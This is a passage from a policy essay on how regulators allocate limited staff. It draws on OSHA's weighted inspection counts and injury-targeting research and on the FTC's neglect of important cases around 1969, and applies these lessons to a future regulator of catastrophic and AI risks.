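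An office with 2,000 hours could do 72 average inspections or 8 of these complex ones. Under a simple count, an office that chose the complex inspections would look one-ninth as productive. With the weights, the complex inspections earn 56 units and the average ones earn 72. The penalty for doing difficult work is much smaller but remains, because the formula counts elapsed days and hours equally, and complex inspections take fewer days per hour of work than average ones.

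The share of inspections that earned additional units fell in the years after the change.

| Fiscal year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspections | 32,005 | 32,396 | 32,023 |
| Share earning additional units | 13.8% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Process-safety inspections | 238 | 137 | 231 |
| Inspections after deaths and catastrophes | 880 | 836 | 941 |

These figures give no sign that the weights moved inspectors towards difficult cases, perhaps because managers who earn more units don't get more money or staff. But they don't prove that the weights failed. OSHA published no comparable figures for the years before 2015, so the share may have risen when the system began and then fallen again. A new administration with different priorities took office in January 2017, and there is no similar agency without weights to compare OSHA with.

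Even so, federal inspectors did 606 process-safety inspections in these three years, whereas the Chemical Safety Board counted only 86 in eight industries in the decade before the Texas City explosion. The two counts may not cover quite the same plants. Most of the increase was probably due to a national programme that told OSHA's offices to inspect chemical plants, since the offices would find a direct instruction harder to ignore than the chance of a better score.

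### How the weights changed in 2019

OSHA then revised the system because the original weights measured how much work an inspection took rather than how much good it did. Starting in fiscal year 2020, the agency multiplied the effort each kind of inspection takes by a factor for its importance. The last column of the table shows the number of units per unit of effort for each kind of work.

| Kind of inspection | Effort (average inspection = 1) | Units | Units for each unit of effort |
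|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and other significant cases | 5.5 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Deaths and catastrophes; process safety | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Planned inspections for falls, electrical hazards and similar dangers | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Planned inspections for amputation hazards, combustible dust, heat and similar dangers | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the memo announcing the change, OSHA stressed "complex enforcement activity focused on the most hazardous workplaces" and gave process safety as an example. Yet the change cut process-safety inspections from seven units to five, and a planned inspection for fall hazards now earned three times as many units for the same effort, so offices that wanted a high score had an incentive to favor fall inspections. If the old weight of seven better reflected the work in a process-safety inspection, the difference is more than eightfold.

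OSHA had a good reason for this. Falls, electrocutions and the other hazards in that group are the leading causes of death on American building sites, and inspecting for them may well save more lives per hour than visiting a refinery. But the example shows that a weighting system protects work on rare disasters only while managers choose to weight that work heavily. When OSHA applied the new weights to its 2018 inspections, the share earning additional units rose from about 12 per cent to about 46 per cent. A reader who saw only the totals might have thought that inspectors had taken on far more difficult work, although the inspections were the same.

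OSHA also planned to give offices one unit of credit for every nine complaints handled by telephone, fax or email. It described such tasks as important but acknowledged that they took time away from inspections. Staff will hide or resent the time they spend on small cases if those cases earn no credit, but if they earn too much, small cases become the easiest way to reach a target.

### Choosing better targets with the same staff

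OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with state agencies' help, can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them (Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024)). It might therefore prevent more harm by choosing different workplaces to inspect than by inspecting slightly more of them.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA programme that assigned some inspections at random, which let them compare inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. This implies that a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that period.

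Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. On these figures, 1,000 inspections would prevent as many as 4,800 serious injuries instead of 2,400, without additional inspectors. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well, and injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

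These are estimates of what OSHA could have achieved, since it didn't choose its inspections this way. Employers might also change how they record injuries once they learn that a program uses the records to select them for inspection. Even so, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson and colleagues' summary of their research in The Regulatory Review, makes a good case that agencies short of money should try this method.

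The method doesn't transfer easily to disasters, because a program can learn to predict only what has happened often enough to leave a pattern. Thousands of workplaces with dozens of injuries each provide plenty of examples. But suppose a country has 150 refineries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion in any year. Explosions will then happen about once every seven years, and collecting 100 examples would take more than 600 years. By then the refineries in the early records would have little in common with those still operating. For a harm that has never happened, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help, there are no examples to learn from.

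Better targeting of ordinary injuries could even make matters worse for rare ones. Predicting injuries more accurately would probably have put the Texas City refinery even further down the list of targets.

A regulator can try to predict dangerous conditions instead of disasters. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, describes an attempt by University of Pennsylvania researchers to do this using OSHA's inspections from 2008 and 2009. According to the article, inspectors who rely on injury rates visit many firms that obey the rules and miss some that expose workers to conditions "that have not yet caused grave harm". The researchers planned to combine what inspectors had found with several dozen other facts about each workplace. They suspected that financial trouble and breaches of other agencies' rules would be better warning signs than injuries.

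If small breaches do signal a risk of disaster, a regulator responsible for preventing disasters could use them to choose where to inspect. It could get this information from other agencies' records without handling the small breaches itself. To learn which signs matter, it would also need to have inspected enough places, including some that looked safe. Otherwise, it would only confirm what its inspectors already believed.

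### Choosing cases from the mailbag

The FTC could ignore minor cases long before it received millions of complaints a year, but it used that freedom poorly. In 1969, a few months after researchers working with the campaigner Ralph Nader published a scathing report on the agency, President Nixon asked the American Bar Association to study it. The Senate Committee on Commerce (1970) reprinted the association's findings in *Nomination of Miles W. Kirkpatrick*, the record of a hearing on whether Kirkpatrick, who had chaired the study, should run the FTC.

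The bar association's panel found that the FTC relied almost entirely on outside complaints to detect unfair practices. More than 12,000 arrived each year, and fairly junior staff decided which ones to pursue. Their manual covered when to open a file but not how to judge a case's importance. The agency had set up a planning office in the early 1960s, but it consisted of one officer, an economist and a secretary. When the officer died, nobody replaced him for almost a year.

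The panel's favourite example was the Bureau of Textiles and Furs, which mostly pursued technical mistakes on clothing labels. By 1969 the bureau accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the formal investigations the FTC opened, up from about 12 per cent in 1961. It cost about $1.7 million a year, while the FTC spent $1.4 million enforcing the law against harmful mergers during the largest merger wave in the country's history.

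| | 1961 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Textile and fur investigations opened | 241 | 238 |
| Antitrust investigations opened | 884 | 181 |
| Other deceptive-practice investigations opened | 899 | 192 |

As the table shows, the bureau's share grew because the rest of the agency opened far fewer investigations, not because the bureau opened more. The FTC's budget and staff were growing at the time, so a simple shortage of staff hours doesn't explain the decline. Violations of the labelling laws were also easier to prove than other offences, which under the multitask model would explain why this work held up when other work did not. The panel mainly blamed poor leadership, though it agreed that Congress often gave the FTC new duties without enough money to carry them out.

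The FTC had itself seen part of the problem two years earlier, when it wrote of the "haphazard character" of a caseload that arrived "over the transom" (FTC, 1967). In its annual report for 1969, it defended its heavy use of guidance and voluntary promises by saying that pursuing every case separately would have swamped the agency. The panel replied that hardly anyone checked whether companies kept those promises.

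### What planning achieved at the FTC

The FTC reorganised within about a year, creating an Office of Policy Planning and Evaluation that it said would help it "eliminate the pursuit of the trivial". Over the following decades the agency moved from clothing labels to much more important cases, and hardly anyone disputes that it improved.

Hyman and Kovacic (2015), in *Can't Anyone Here Play This Game?*, argue that the panel's threat to have the agency closed unless it changed also drove the FTC to take on more than it could manage. By 1974 it was pursuing monopoly cases against the bread, breakfast cereal, photocopier and oil-refining industries all at once, before it had built the teams to win them. Even then, a senator complained that it spent too much time on "cases of small consequence". Large companies fought back through Congress, which put the agency's existence at risk. Hyman and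 Kovacic both worked at the FTC and admit to admiring it, but they criticize the agency as much as they criticize its critics.

Richard Posner, who later became a judge, was the only member of the panel who refused to join its report. He predicted that the FTC's leaders would keep avoiding powerful opponents, because consumers could do nothing to advance the leaders' careers. Hyman and Kovacic think he underestimated how much bringing a big case can help an official's reputation, especially if the official leaves before the case is lost. A regulator of catastrophic risks could have the same problem if its leaders prefer a dramatic case against a famous company to years of patient evaluation.

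Hyman and Kovacic also defend some small cases. A dispute over little money can settle a legal principle that the agency later needs in a large case. Small cases give junior lawyers experience, and an occasional one reminds other firms that the law still applies. A regulator can get all three benefits from a modest number of well-chosen cases, without pursuing every complaint.

### Who loses when an agency can say no

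Giving a regulator this freedom harms people whose complaints it turns down, though at the FTC the harm was probably smaller than it sounds. The agency opened 611 formal investigations in 1969, or one for every 20 letters, so most people who wrote to it already got little from it. When it won a case, it could only order the company to stop, and the customer who had complained got no money back.

Relying on letters also failed people who didn't write any. The panel found that the FTC had spent almost no time on local frauds against poor families until a year or two before the study. It wanted the agency to set up task forces in major cities to pursue these frauds, and to find a way for cheated customers to recover their losses. Although the panel wanted the FTC to give up trivial cases for important ones, it did not treat these frauds as trivial just because they were small by most economic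 measures.

People disagree about where to draw that line. Hyman and Kovacic point out that an influential 1924 study suggested all consumer protection was trivial compared with the FTC's work on competition. The panel quoted that study to support its own complaint, even though the panel considered consumer protection one of the agency's main jobs. A regulator with full discretion could likewise call a grievance minor because its staff find it dull.

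In Britain, a separate ombudsman handles many small financial grievances and can decide an individual customer's dispute with a bank. This lets the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), concentrate on practices that harm many people, while individuals can still have their complaints heard. But the ombudsman's decisions can also affect what firms think the rules are. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) found that the FCA and the ombudsman worked hard to coordinate but had not yet convinced firms that they had succeeded. It also found that the FCA did not link the results of its interventions to their costs, so it could not be sure it had chosen the most cost-effective ones.

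### When each remedy suits a regulator of catastrophic risk

Moving minor cases to a separate body makes most sense when the law requires someone to handle all of them, the cases need different skills from the serious work, and they seldom reveal a serious danger. Complaints about chatbot subscriptions meet all three conditions, while small building works in a tower block may not meet the last two. The new body needs its own funding, or the legislature will only have split the same staff between two offices. It also needs a quick way to pass the regulator the rare complaint that does reveal a serious danger.

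Ring-fenced money suits work that no one is waiting for, such as unannounced inspections or searches for unreported dangers. It should cover follow-up as well as the search, and legislators should check what happens to the rest of the budget. Where the regulated companies pay, as they do at the FDA, they will want something in return, but it should not be a deadline for approval. The legislature should also revisit the terms more often than once a decade, because the danger the money was set aside for may have become less important.

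Weighted counts can help an agency with thousands of inspections and many local offices, where managers can't judge each case themselves. A regulator that evaluates 20 AI models a year doesn't need them, because its head can read every evaluation and ask outside experts whether it was thorough. If a larger regulator uses weights, it should base them on the harm at stake and publish the raw number of each kind of inspection beside the weighted total.

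Better targeting is most useful when there are many sites and frequent warning signs, such as leaks at chemical plants or trains passing red signals. It helps less with the most advanced AI models, because only a few companies develop them and a regulator can watch them all. The regulator's difficulty there is deciding which dangers to look for, and past cases are a poor guide to that.

Letting a regulator decline cases is the cheapest remedy and the one the others most depend on, because neither better targeting nor weighted counts will free much time for a regulator that must answer every complaint in full. But the FTC and the Financial Services Authority both had this freedom and still neglected important work for years. Legislators could guard against this by letting a regulator decline minor cases while requiring it to work on serious ones, for example by setting a minimum number of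 full inspections each year. California's yearly inspections of every refinery show that a regulator that also handles ordinary workplace injuries can meet such a minimum. Inspectors may do cursory inspections just to reach the required number, so someone outside the agency would have to check the quality of the inspections as well as the number.
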